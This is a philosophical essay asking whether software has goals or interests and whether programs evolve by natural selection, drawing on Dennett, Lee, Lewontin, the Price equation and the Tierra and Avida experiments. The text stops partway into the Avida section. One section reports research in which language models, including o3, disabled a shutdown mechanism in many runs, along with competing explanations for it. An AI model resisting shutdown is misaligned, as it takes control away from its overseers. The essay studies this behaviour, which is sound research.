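Many philosophers would rather not count the ball as goal-directed. Ernest Nagel excluded it because it has no parts that respond to one another. Francis Heylighen requires a goal-directed system to be far from equilibrium, which roughly means that energy has to keep flowing through it. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) is about Lenia, a simulated world in which simple rules update every point on a grid and some patterns hold together and move about like small animals. These patterns are an awkward case for Heylighen because they meet many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness, but nothing in Lenia clearly plays the part of energy. Lenia is also an automaton in the strict sense.

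Another problem is deciding what a system's goal is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure based on how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, but acknowledges that the result depends heavily on what one chooses to look at. If we look only at a system's own actions, every deterministic system, including the elevator controller, gets the highest possible score, because its goal could have been to do exactly what it did. The measure is informative only when the goal is something beyond those actions, such as getting the cabin to a certain floor.

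Michael Levin is willing to start with the thermostat. His paper *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* argues that human goals must have evolved from very primitive versions, and suggests that simple self-regulating circuits are the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. But an ancestor of something need not be a small amount of it. Feathers evolved before flight, for example, and having them was not a slight form of flying. Regulation may likewise be part of having an interest in something without itself being a faint interest.

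Software can be goal-directed, then, and some of it is more so than a thermostat. But this doesn't refute Dennett's claim about interests, because a system can pursue a goal without serving its own interests. A torpedo that homes in on a ship, for example, destroys itself when it succeeds.

### Activity that keeps itself going

The philosopher Hans Jonas criticised the 1943 essay for confusing *serving* a purpose with *having* one. A torpedo serves the purposes of the navy that fires it. Jonas observed that a feedback machine exists whether or not it is running, whereas an organism has to keep exchanging matter with its surroundings to exist. He thought this gives an organism a stake in what happens to it.

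Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno turned a similar idea into a definition of function in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009). They say that a part of a system has a function if it meets three conditions.

1. The part helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
2. The organisation of the system produces and maintains the part.
3. The system contains different structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

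A heart qualifies because it keeps blood moving through the body, and the body builds and feeds the heart. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat vaporises more wax and draws in more air, but it doesn't qualify because it has no distinct parts that do different jobs. The definition doesn't refer to ancestors, so it offers an alternative to the view that selection confers functions. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama take the same approach to behaviour, grounding the difference between getting something right and getting it wrong in self-maintenance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that an observer or designer usually specifies a machine's goal, whereas a living organisation produces its own most basic goal, which is to become and remain viable.

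This definition fits Dennett's view better than competition did, because it includes the liver cells that do routine work in comfortable surroundings. But Pacific salmon die after spawning, so it is hard to explain the function of their eggs as maintaining the fish. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno later answered that the organisation can extend over more than one generation. McShea and Babcock object that an embryo is becoming something new, not merely maintaining itself as it was. They add that a hurricane produces its own eye and eye wall, which help to keep the storm going. They accept that hurricanes lack the full closed loop of production that the theory requires, but still regard them as goal-directed.

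Gabriel and Goldman, who worked at Sun Microsystems, wanted software to do something of this kind. They borrowed the biologist Humberto Maturana's word "autopoietic" for a system that continually recreates itself, and called a system that produces something else "allopoietic". Nearly all software is allopoietic. A bank's program, for example, should handle payments correctly, and its own condition matters only if it affects the payments. Gabriel and Goldman compare such programs to the watch in Immanuel Kant's discussion of organisms, whose wheels exist for one another but don't make one another.

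Gabriel and Goldman propose surrounding a program's working components with a second layer of small programs, called epimodules, that would attach to the components and look after them. An epimodule could pause its component and test it, or install a new version and go back to the old one if the tests failed. If a component had a fault whose effects built up over time, the epimodule could start a fresh copy, send the work there and shut the old one down. Gabriel and Goldman liken this to the orderly suicide of cells. They also suggest that overloaded components could give off something like a smell, which, if strong enough, would cause the system to make more copies of them.

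An epimodule would satisfy the first of the three conditions, because it keeps the system working. The second is harder to meet, because something would also have to produce and repair the epimodules. Gabriel and Goldman want the outer layer to recreate itself, and they imagine epimodules that feed on a healthy system and breed. They admit they don't know much about what these parts should be like.

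Suppose someone did build the whole thing. A fresh copy of a component would be a new running process that the system had made in fresh memory. Whether this counts as producing a part depends on what parts have to be. If they have to be material, no software qualifies, because people make and maintain the chips. If a pattern of activity is enough, a running process has a better claim than a program stored on a disk. Unlike the stored program, a process deteriorates as errors accumulate, until something fails, which is why rebooting is, as Gabriel and Goldman say, "a common resort".

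Edward Lee makes the more promising choice in *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, where the individual member of a technospecies is an *executing* program. He claims that Wikipedia's software has several features of a living thing. For instance, it needs electricity as nourishment, and it repairs itself by detecting vandalism. In his essay on Plato and the Nerd, he adds that it "even dreams", meaning that it indexes its pages in the background.

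The repair claim is the important one, but detecting vandalism protects the articles, while human volunteers and engineers look after the software and the servers. This dependence alone doesn't settle the matter, since a tapeworm also relies on its host to digest its food. But the tapeworm builds its own body from what it absorbs, whereas Wikipedia's software does almost none of the work of building itself. It is quite plausible that Wikipedia together with its staff, volunteers and donors maintains itself, but the purposes would then belong to an organisation that consists largely of people.

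In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors. Such a robot could detect damage to its own body and would have to keep its internal condition within safe limits, as an organism does when it regulates its temperature and blood sugar, a process called homeostasis. Man and Damasio thought a machine needs to be vulnerable before anything can matter to it.

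In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tried a version of this in software. They trained an artificial neural network to recognise images of digits or clothing, and made its classifications affect how fast its own units learned, so its decisions changed its ability to make later ones. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the researchers changed which labels went with which images, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest.

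This is a real step beyond the elevator controller, whose decisions do not affect its ability to decide. But the researchers chose what would help or harm the network, and a network that learns badly still exists. So does a robot with torn skin, unless it is made of something that falls apart without constant repair. Even if Man and Damasio's robots did have something to lose, it would belong to the whole robot rather than to a routine in its controller. Like a heart in an animal, the routine would have a function because it helped to keep the robot going, and it would not need interests of its own.

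### Discriminating and noticing

Dennett similarly wrote that deep learning "discriminates but doesn't notice". Any automaton with two different responses can discriminate. A network can sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous, perhaps better than most people, but a mistake does it no harm. A person about to eat the mushroom has a reason to notice the difference.

Edward Lee replied that a single neuron does no better, since neurons by themselves have nothing like comprehension. Taken at face value, this compares a part with a whole. Dennett claimed that complete deep learning systems don't notice things, so they should be compared with a complete brain, or better still an animal. A mushroom-picker can notice that a mushroom is poisonous even though no single neuron does.

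Lee may have intended the comparison, however. He says that an AI whose outputs need a human to give them meaning works much like neurons in a brain. The whole is then the person and the machine together, and that whole can notice poisonous mushrooms. Read this way, Lee does not confuse part and whole, but he concedes Dennett's claim that the machine alone does not notice anything.

The exchange is stranger given Dennett's own theory that some neurons compete for their living. If he was right, data that was relevant to those neurons only as "food" would be relevant enough, because they would need it to survive. A deep learning network doesn't starve when the data stops, so data is its "food" only figuratively.

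### Agents that run for hours

Dennett and Lee wrote before AI agents became common. Such an agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools such as a web browser. It can work on a programming task for hours and try another method when the first one fails, so it is far more persistent and plastic than a thermostat. It still fits the definition of a reactive automaton. Its state is the accumulated text and files, its inputs include the results of its commands, and the trained network supplies the function, usually with some chance involved, as in the bacterium. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* claims that such agents "generate, prioritize, and modify their own objectives", and calls this "synthetic teleology". But the goals they choose are mostly steps towards something a user has asked for. Shea thinks that a fuller kind of agency also requires mechanisms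 that give a system unity of purpose. Looking inside a system may not settle what its goals are, since *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a goal depends partly on the system's surroundings and reports that classifiers trained on a network's internal activity failed to detect goal-directedness.

Researchers have also tested whether models act to stay in operation. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems on a computer that the models could control. Partway through, the models were notified that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. They could accept this or disable the shutdown. In an early round, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when no instruction told it to allow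 the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when one did. In some later versions of the test, a model interfered in as many as 97 percent of runs, while other models hardly ever did. The results also depended on how strongly the wording suggested that the model's survival was at stake.

This might be a drive to survive, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought confusion about instructions was more likely, because the models had also been told to finish the problems. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. The Palisade researchers then tried more explicit wording, and some models still interfered. Imitation could explain part of this, since language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. Training that rewards finished tasks may also have taught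 the models to remove obstacles. These explanations are hard to tell apart when being shut down also means failing the task. A better test would use a task that the model could finish only by letting the computer restart. If a model resisted even then, it would be fair to say that it was directed at staying on, though switching it off would still not destroy it, because the trained network remains in storage.

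## Whether populations of programs evolve by natural selection

Edward Lee's reply to Dennett depends on the ancestry of programs, not on how a single AI agent behaves in a shutdown test. He claims that today's programs descend from programs that spread while their rivals died out. His comparison with living things fails unless this process is natural selection in Darwin's sense.

Programmers usually use "software evolution" to mean how one program changes during its life, much as a person grows up and ages. Meir Lehman began studying these changes in the late 1960s by following large programs through years of revision, and he condensed his findings into a set of laws. According to *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, two of these laws are that a program in real-world use becomes less satisfactory unless developers keep adapting it, and that it becomes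 harder to change unless somebody works to simplify it. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, Lee sets this usage aside and discusses populations of programs, which change because some members reproduce more than others.

### Lewontin's conditions

The best-known summary of what natural selection requires comes from the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*. He gave three conditions.

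1. Individuals in a population vary in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. These differences are heritable, so parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more.

Lewontin named no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for cultural inheritance, so it doesn't matter that programs have no genes. He didn't require scarcity either. In his example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and if one divides faster, its share of the population rises, although neither takes anything from the other. These bacteria evolve even though they get everything they need, as Dennett says the parts of a computer do. So a program could evolve without having to compete for power, and we couldn't conclude that it had to compete just because it had evolved.

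Software varies, since there are dozens of text editors and many ways to sort a list. Programmers also copy it a lot. In 2017 Cristina Lopes and colleagues examined 4.5 million projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The projects contained 428 million files, but only 85 million different ones. The researchers left out "forks", copies of whole projects that users make through the site itself, so the true amount of copying was even greater.

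Programs reproduce at very different rates. Lee says in the FUTURES Podcast's *Coevolution of Humans and Machines w/ Edward A. Lee* that most of the software he has written sits in backup storage and will never run again, while some software ends up in libraries, collections of code for other programmers to use.

The heredity condition is harder to check because it concerns success as well as resemblance. A student's homework may contain an exact copy of a very popular library, but this won't make other people copy the homework. The library has reproduced once more, but the program containing it will probably leave no descendants. Lewontin's conditions therefore fit components better than whole applications, which helps Lee, since his dispute with Dennett was about components.

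### What counts as a birth

Lee treats running programs as the individuals in a population, and he says the members of a technospecies can "interbreed". His example is JavaScript, a language in which programmers typically build an application by combining modules they have downloaded. He says programs give birth "with the help of humans", and programmers supply the mutations when they stitch together existing code and add a little of their own.

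Lee counts each running program as an individual, which causes a problem. If someone opens a spell checker ten times, ten individuals are born, but all of them come from the same stored file and none comes from another running program. When a programmer changes the spell checker, she changes the stored code. Variation and heredity therefore belong to the code, not to the running programs that Lee counts as individuals.

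The philosopher David Hull distinguished replicators from interactors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, an interactor deals with its environment as a cohesive whole, and the result affects which replicators get copied. In animals, genes are replicators and bodies are interactors. In software, the stored code would be the replicator and the running program the interactor.

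The repair weakens Lee's argument in the Viewpoint that programs are better candidates for evolution than memes. He argues this because a running program reacts to its surroundings and needs electricity. But the code that passes from one generation to the next is a text, which does neither and in that respect is very like a meme.

It is also unclear which copies to count. A phone company may install its calculator on a billion phones without anyone writing a new calculator from it, while an obscure open-source calculator may be the ancestor of thirty others. The phone company's program is a great success if we count installations but a failure if we count modified descendants. For Lewontin's purposes the modified descendants matter more, because only they can vary and have descendants of their own. The installed copies are more like worker bees, which leave no offspring but bring in the food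 that lets the queen produce more.

Lee's definition of a species has similar problems. Python programs often call code written in C, so code crosses the boundaries between languages. And a module that a programmer adds to an application is not much like one of two parents. Lee later found a better comparison in his summer school slides, *Are We In Control?* (2022), which have the heading "Horizontal Code Transfer", after the horizontal gene transfer by which bacteria acquire genes from organisms other than their parents. *Steps towards an Ecology for the Internet* (2025) makes the same comparison for open-source software.

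On the podcast, Lee uses gene transfer to argue that random mutation is too slow to explain how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. This overstates the case, since tuberculosis bacteria become resistant almost entirely through their own mutations. But biologists accept that bacteria get many of their genes from bacteria other than their parents, and they handle this by following genes instead of whole organisms. One could follow modules in the same way, even when an application contains code from forty sources and has no obvious parent.

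### Separating selection from redesign

Suppose a feature becomes more common among programs. Programs with the feature may have left more descendants, or programmers may simply have added it to programs that lacked it. An equation published by George Price in 1970 separates these contributions:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is the value of some trait in a parent, and *w* is the number of descendants that parent leaves. Their averages over the population are *z̄* and *w̄*. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more descendants. Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between a parent and its own descendants, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance part is usually called the selection term, and the other part the transmission term.

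In an invented example, 50 of 100 software projects have automatic saving (*z* = 1) and 50 do not (*z* = 0). Each project with automatic saving leaves 3 descendants, and each of the others leaves 1. If the descendants are faithful copies, the next generation has 150 projects with the feature and 50 without, so its share rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The equation gives the same increase of 0.25, which is the covariance (0.5) divided by the average number of descendants (2).

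Now suppose programmers remove automatic saving from a fifth of the 150 projects that inherited it, or 30 projects. The share is then 120 out of 200, or 0.60. Selection still contributes +0.25, but the programmers' changes contribute −0.15, so the share rises by only 0.10.

If they removed the feature from a third of the inherited copies, the share would stay at exactly 0.50. All of Lewontin's conditions would hold, and selection would be strong, but the population would not change. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) found counterexamples to short summaries like Lewontin's, and the equation shows how one can arise.

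Conversely, the share of projects with automatic saving can rise without any selection. Suppose every project leaves 2 descendants, whether or not it has the feature, and programmers add the feature to half of the copies that lack it. The share again rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and a graph of it would look the same as in the original case.

Programmers' decisions can contribute to both terms. A programmer who looks at two projects and copies the one with automatic saving is selecting, as a farmer does when choosing seed. If the programmer instead copies a project and then adds automatic saving, they are changing what the copy inherits. So we can't tell whether software evolves by selection from the fact that people make deliberate decisions.

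The covariance in the equation can be positive even when the trait had no effect on reproduction. For example, if a company that hosts many of the projects without automatic saving goes bankrupt, those projects may leave fewer descendants through drift, for reasons unrelated to saving. To show selection, a researcher needs to count descendants and also find evidence that the trait caused the difference in reproduction.

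### Clear and marginal cases

Godfrey-Smith developed a more flexible approach in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He argued that many collections of things meet the minimal conditions for evolution by natural selection, but only some can produce anything as intricate as an eye. He called the clear cases paradigm Darwinian populations and the doubtful ones marginal, with many degrees between them.

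Several features make a population a clearer case of evolution by natural selection. Copying should be faithful, but not so perfect that nothing new appears. Success should depend more on what individuals are like than on where they are. Small changes in an individual should usually make only small differences to its success. He called this property continuity, and it lets selection improve a design step by step.

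Software does very well on faithful copying, but less well on the link between a program's success and the program's own features, since a web browser may spread because a manufacturer installed it on every new computer. Continuity looks like its weakest point, because one wrong character can stop a program from working.

Needing outside help to be copied does not prevent software from evolving by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith uses the term "scaffolded reproducers" for things that outside machinery copies, such as genes and viruses, which rely on a cell. Lewontin described an especially simple case, in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA molecules with raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA. Some of the copies contained mistakes. The original RNA and one mutant both doubled in 1.0 minute, but when the researchers added a substance that interferes with copying, the original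 took 4.1 minutes and the mutant took 2.0. The mutant therefore took over wherever the substance was present. The RNA evolved even though it did nothing to obtain the enzyme or the raw materials.

Programs fit this category, with computers and people as the outside machinery. Unlike enzymes, though, programmers have opinions about which version would be better. In his discussion of culture, Godfrey-Smith notes that imitation is most Darwinian when each person copies one identifiable model. If people survey many models and work out something new from them, no single model is the parent. By that standard, a programmer who forks a project and changes three lines takes part in a fairly clear Darwinian process, while one who studies five programs and then writes a sixth does not.

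Dennett used Godfrey-Smith's diagrams in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* to argue that human culture began as a nearly blind Darwinian process and gradually became "de-Darwinized" as people came to understand what they were making. His account therefore allows for software that is partly evolved and partly designed. He and Lee disagree about where most software falls between the two.

### Boatbuilders, predators and foresight

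Alain's fishing boats show why good intentions don't prevent selection, since a builder's confidence in a new hull won't keep it afloat. One of Lee's slides pairs Alain's words with the *Vasa*, a Swedish warship that had experienced builders but sank in 1628, barely a mile into its first voyage. Lee says users play the same role for software as the sea does for boats, determining which survive.

However, the sea only removes bad boats. It doesn't explain where the good ones come from, since builders use foresight to design them. A biological mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful, but programmers usually make a change because they expect it to help. They can also combine several changes that would be useless separately.

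Lee answers that this is "facilitated evolution", which is still evolution. He compares it to the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. The zoologist Andrew Parker attributed the explosion to the first eyes, which allowed predators to find prey. On this theory, predators sped up the evolution of other species by killing many of their members. But a predator affects which animals survive, not which mutations they have. Programmers affect both, and the comparison covers only their effect on which programs survive, which nobody disputes. A closer comparison would be a genetic engineer who inserts a gene for drought resistance into maize. Farmers may then spread the new maize by choosing to plant it, but their selection doesn't explain how the maize got the gene.

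Lee's better answer is that programmers foresee much less than they think. In his essay *Are We Losing Control?*, he writes that he long believed his designs were purely the result of his own decisions, and he calls this belief an illusion. Some evidence also suggests that programmers are poor at predicting which changes will succeed. In 2009 Ron Kohavi and his colleagues reported on experiments at Microsoft in which some users received a new version of a product and others kept the old one. Only about a third of the changes improved what they were meant to improve. When a company tries many changes and keeps those that work, selection explains a good deal of the result, even though an engineer had a reason for every change.

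Selection explains some components better than others. Lee's claim is much more convincing for a social network's layout, which may have survived twenty such experiments without anyone understanding why people prefer it, than for an error-correcting code. An engineer who derives the code from a mathematical proof knows that it will work before anyone uses it.

### Whether software is too brittle

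Before Lee took up the subject, Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, had raised a different objection in *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier 2000), complaining that software "breaks before it bends". A program may not run at all after a slight change, whereas a slightly altered animal usually still works. As programs grow, old code and small incompatibilities make them ever harder to change. Researchers had by then spent more than a decade trying to produce software by Darwinian methods. Lanier thought they had a few impressive results but nothing that improved software in general, so he would not count on these methods to write code.

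In Godfrey-Smith's terms, Lanier is saying that software lacks continuity. Eric Schulte, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues tested this in 2014 by making random changes to the code of 22 programs, including 14 in real use. The program still passed its tests after over 30 percent of the changes. Some of these changes may have done damage that the tests missed, but the programs were still far less brittle than most programmers would expect.

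Lanier himself gives a reason to doubt that brittleness separates software from life, which is that both have layers that change at different speeds. Bacteria quickly adapt to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, just as a programmer can quickly write a small web program but can't easily replace the operating system underneath it. In every example he knows of, whatever can change fast can't change much. This would slow evolution at the deeper levels of software, as it does in animals, but wouldn't prevent it.

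His objection also applies less to Lee than to the researchers he had in mind, who wanted programs to improve without programmers. In Lee's account, programmers make the changes, and they seldom release a version that won't start. Their skill compensates for brittleness, but it also means that foresight explains more of the improvement.

Lanier's report on Darwinian programming is out of date. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes two systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, that repeatedly generate variants of a program and keep those that score well. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a rule for assigning jobs to computers that recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. So at least one piece of software in large-scale use literally came from selection. However, the variants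 aren't random, since a language model trained on human writing proposes them. People also decide what earns a high score.

### The record of deployed software

The harder question is whether selection has shaped ordinary software, which nobody bred in this way. Researchers have applied the methods of evolutionary biology to several large collections of such software.

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of packages. Each package comes with a list of the others it needs and, sometimes, those it cannot run alongside. In 2011 Miguel Fortuna, Juan Bonachela and Simon Levin analysed these lists for ten releases, from 1996 to 2009, during which Debian grew from 474 packages to more than 23,000. The packages increasingly formed modules, or clusters with many internal links and few links to other clusters. Conflicts became more common within modules, but relatively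 less common between them. When the researchers simulated installing packages at random, a larger share worked in the more modular releases.

Modularity was therefore useful, but this doesn't show that it spread for that reason. Debian's volunteers may have arranged the packages that way on purpose. The pattern also doesn't rule out drift. In 2008 Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde showed that a network can become modular only because new parts begin as copies of old ones and then lose or gain a few links.

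A study of Linux gives the clearest evidence of foresight. In 2010 Koon-Kiu Yan, Mark Gerstein and colleagues compared the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with the bacterium *E. coli*. They mapped which of about 12,000 Linux functions call which others, and which of about 1,400 bacterial genes control which others. The bacterial network is a pyramid, in which about nine in ten genes control no others. Only about one in eight Linux functions calls no others, which makes that network top-heavy, and many functions rely on a small set of general-purpose ones.

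The two networks also change differently. In bacteria, the most highly connected genes change slowly. This is expected if mutations are blind, because damage to a gene that affects many others is usually fatal. In Linux, the functions that many others rely on change quickly. Drift would not make them change faster than the rest, and selection among blind changes should slow them down. They probably change quickly because programmers keep improving the functions that matter most and repair whatever breaks as a result. In the Price equation, this belongs to the transmission term.

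Software and bacteria look more alike in how common each component is. Tin Yau Pang and Sergei Maslov (2013) compared the genes in about 500 bacterial species with the packages on over 2 million Linux computers. In both cases, most components are rare and a few are very common, and the distribution has an extra peak for components that nearly every genome or computer has. A component also tends to be more common if more components depend on it, directly or indirectly.

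This is good evidence that packages spread partly because other packages need them, which is a real difference in what they do. But it doesn't show that the common packages are better than the alternatives. A programmer may have picked one of two equally good compression libraries by chance, and every later program built on hers then needed that library too. Pang and Maslov argue that any modular system with many layers of dependency will have a similar distribution, so the resemblance to genomes is weak evidence that selection produced the distribution in software.

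Programming languages have left a better record of ancestry. In *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages*, Valverde and Solé (2015) used Wikipedia's lists of which languages influenced which to reconstruct a family tree of 347 languages over 59 years, beginning in 1952. The tree contains the main families that historians recognise, with many links between branches where one language borrowed from another. New languages appeared in bursts, often when a new technology created new uses for them.

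The tree is strong evidence of descent with modification, which can occur without selection. The bursts alone don't reveal their cause. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* notes that drift tends to produce gradual change in DNA sequences and basic vocabulary, which might suggest that the bursts come from selection. But Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues argue in *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution* that slow changes in connected parts can trigger an abrupt change in the whole.

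The popularity of programming languages is just as hard to interpret. *A cultural diffusion model for the rise and fall of programming languages* (Valverde and Solé, 2015) accounts for the statistics of this rise and fall with a simple model in which programmers take up languages that others use, or stop using them.

Valverde, Vidiella and Duran-Nebreda (2025), in *The Evolutionary Ecology of Software*, describe a more general model that makes the alternatives easier to compare. The chance that someone adopts a variant is proportional to

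*e*^(*βz*) × *p*^*J*

where *z* is how good the variant is, *β* is how clearly people can see this, *p* is the share of people who already use it, and *J* is the strength of imitation. If *β* is 0 and *J* is 1, people copy each other at random, which is drift. If *β* is positive, better variants have an advantage, which is selection. If *J* is greater than 1, people favour whatever is already popular, and a better newcomer may fail.

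Suppose a new language has one user in a community of *N* programmers. To spread, it must be at least *N*^(*J* − 1) times as attractive as the established language. If *J* is 1.5, it must be 10 times as attractive among 100 programmers and 1,000 times as attractive among a million. In a large community, a language can therefore stay dominant long after better ones exist. Neither drift alone nor quality would explain its success, and we couldn't tell from a chart of its popularity how it became dominant.

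Valverde and his colleagues also address the structure of programs directly. They describe a model of how a program's network of files grows, which they call tinkering. A new file picks *m* existing files at random. It links to each of them with probability *p* (now a fixed number, not a share of users) and copies each of their links with probability *q*. If the network has *N* files and *L* links, each new file adds on average

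*mp* + *mq* × (*L*/*N*)

links. When *mq* is less than 1, the average number of links per file levels off at *mp*/(1 − *mq*). When *mq* is greater than 1, the average keeps growing as a power of *N*. At exactly 1 it grows with the logarithm of *N*, and this is where real software seems to be.

The model also predicts that the number of files with *k* others depending on them falls roughly as 1/*k*², so files with 20 dependents should be about a quarter as common as files with 10. In XFree86, a system for displaying windows on a screen, the measured exponent was 1.97. The model also reproduces how often small patterns of links occur, although it doesn't represent what a file does or how well it works. Random copying can therefore explain these features of software, and crediting them to selection requires further evidence.

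More copying doesn't necessarily mean more evolution. Valverde and colleagues report that games for the Atari 2600 console became simpler and more repetitive between 1977 and 1982, as companies released more and more clones, and that the market crashed in 1983. Games for another home computer, the VIC-20, kept their complexity until a better machine replaced the VIC-20. The Atari companies may well have been selecting, if they copied the games that sold best. But as the copies grew more alike, selection had less variation to act on.

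None of these studies traced which versions of a component left more descendants and then established why. Deborah Rogers and Paul Ehrlich, from whom Dennett took Alain's boats, came closer to doing this for real boats. In 2008 they compared Polynesian canoes and found that features affecting a canoe's performance had changed more slowly than decorations. They concluded that natural selection had weeded out bad changes to the working parts. This isn't conclusive, because a careful builder might leave the outrigger alone because he knows what it is for. A similar comparison for software would have to separate changes that programmers rejected before release from changes that they released and users then abandoned.

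## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

In deployed software, it is hard to separate what users select from what programmers foresee. Some researchers avoid both by putting small programs that can copy themselves into a computer's memory, introducing occasional small copying errors, and leaving the programs to run. Memory and processor time are limited, so not every copy can last. If these programs develop new parts that seem to have a purpose, no programmer planned or user requested them.

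### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, the biologist Thomas Ray (1991) described Tierra, one of the earliest of these worlds. He simulated a special computer inside a real one, partly so that nothing could escape and spread like a virus, and partly to avoid the brittleness of ordinary machine code, which Lanier later complained about.

Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and programs in it find code by searching for short patterns instead of using numerical addresses. Two of the instructions do nothing except serve as the 0s and 1s in these patterns. If a program calls the pattern 0011, the computer looks for the nearest 1100 and continues from there. A program can therefore still find its own parts after it has moved or changed length.

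Ray wrote one program, the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. It works in four steps.

1. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies the 80 instructions into the new block one at a time.
4. It divides. The copy starts running as a separate program, and the parent goes back to step 2.

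Ray wrote the ancestor to test the system, and it does nothing except copy itself. Its first copy takes 839 computing steps, and each later one takes 813.

He put a single ancestor into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. A scheduler gives each program a little processor time in turn. The system flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and about one bit somewhere in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed. After about 400,000 instructions, about 375 programs and their unfinished copies take up 80 percent of the memory.

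At that point a "reaper" starts removing programs. Each new program joins the bottom of a queue, and the reaper removes the one at the top. A program moves up when one of its instructions fails, and it can move down by carrying out certain difficult instructions correctly, so old and faulty programs tend to go first. Dennett dismissed auctions for processor time as an orderly queue, not a struggle for life. Tierra's queue is also orderly, but programs that work badly are removed sooner.

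### Programs that use their neighbours' code

Short programs that cannot copy themselves usually appear within the first few million instructions of a run. Ray traced one kind to a single flipped bit. The ancestor's copying routine starts with the pattern 1100, and the flip changes this to 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program. A program with this error finds the end marker at the start of its copying routine, measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only those 45, so its offspring has no copying routine.

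The short offspring has no working copying routine, but it can still reproduce by using another program's. Tierra stops programs from writing in one another's memory but lets them run one another's code. When the short program calls its missing routine, the search continues into the programs around it, usually for 200 to 400 instructions. If it reaches a program with a working routine, that routine copies the short program.

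Ray called these short programs parasites. They spread quickly because they have less to copy, but they need hosts nearby. When hosts become rare, the parasites' searches fail, and the failures move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey sometimes do.

The hosts changed as well, and some that were 79 instructions long resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of these hosts, it reproduced a little and then disappeared, although the same parasite could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. A parasite 51 instructions long later overcame this resistance.

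Another descendant, 80 instructions long, differed from the ancestor in 19 of them. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the routine led into code that replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the host's, instead of returning control to the parasite. The parasite's processor time then went into copying the host. Programs of this kind, called "hyper-parasites", drove the parasites to extinction. They were followed by programs of 61 instructions that could copy themselves only when next to others like them, and then by "cheats" of 27 instructions that inserted themselves between these programs.

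The hyper-parasite gives the best reason to say that something in Tierra has a purpose. It measures itself again after every copy, whereas the ancestor does so only once. This extra work would gain it nothing if it were alone, but when parasites are present, it captures their processor time. Nobody wrote the code to do that, and the hyper-parasite's success is hard to explain without mentioning what it does to parasites.

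In one run, programs lost the pattern that marked their end. To find their length, they measured the distance from their beginning to a pattern in the middle and doubled it. Ray argued that the middle pattern had come to mean "center". We need only say that its function was to mark the middle, since programs without it would have copied themselves wrongly.

Other results from Tierra are harder to interpret. In a run of 2.56 billion instructions, programs of 1,180 different lengths appeared, and 367 of these lengths reached at least five individuals. In several long runs, programs about 80 instructions long dominated for hundreds of millions of instructions, until programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them within one or two million. Copying errors would produce many different lengths even if length made no difference to success, so the variety alone doesn't show that selection was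 at work.

### Avida and the 2003 experiment

Avida, a later system, lets researchers reward programs for doing particular tasks. In 2003 Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used it to study how blind variation could produce an organ as complicated as the eye, a problem that had worried Darwin. They supported their method by quoting Dennett, who had written the year before that "evolution will occur whenever and wherever three conditions are met". His conditions were much like Lewontin's.

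Each population began with 3,600 copies of one ancestor program on a grid. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the program and 35 did nothing. When a program finished a copy, the system put it in a neighbouring cell or the parent's own cell, replacing whatever was there. Copying errors changed, added or removed instructions.

The complex feature was a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". A program that performs EQU takes two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of Avida's 26 instructions performs logic. It is called nand, and it gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five nands, working together with other instructions that fetch and store the bits.

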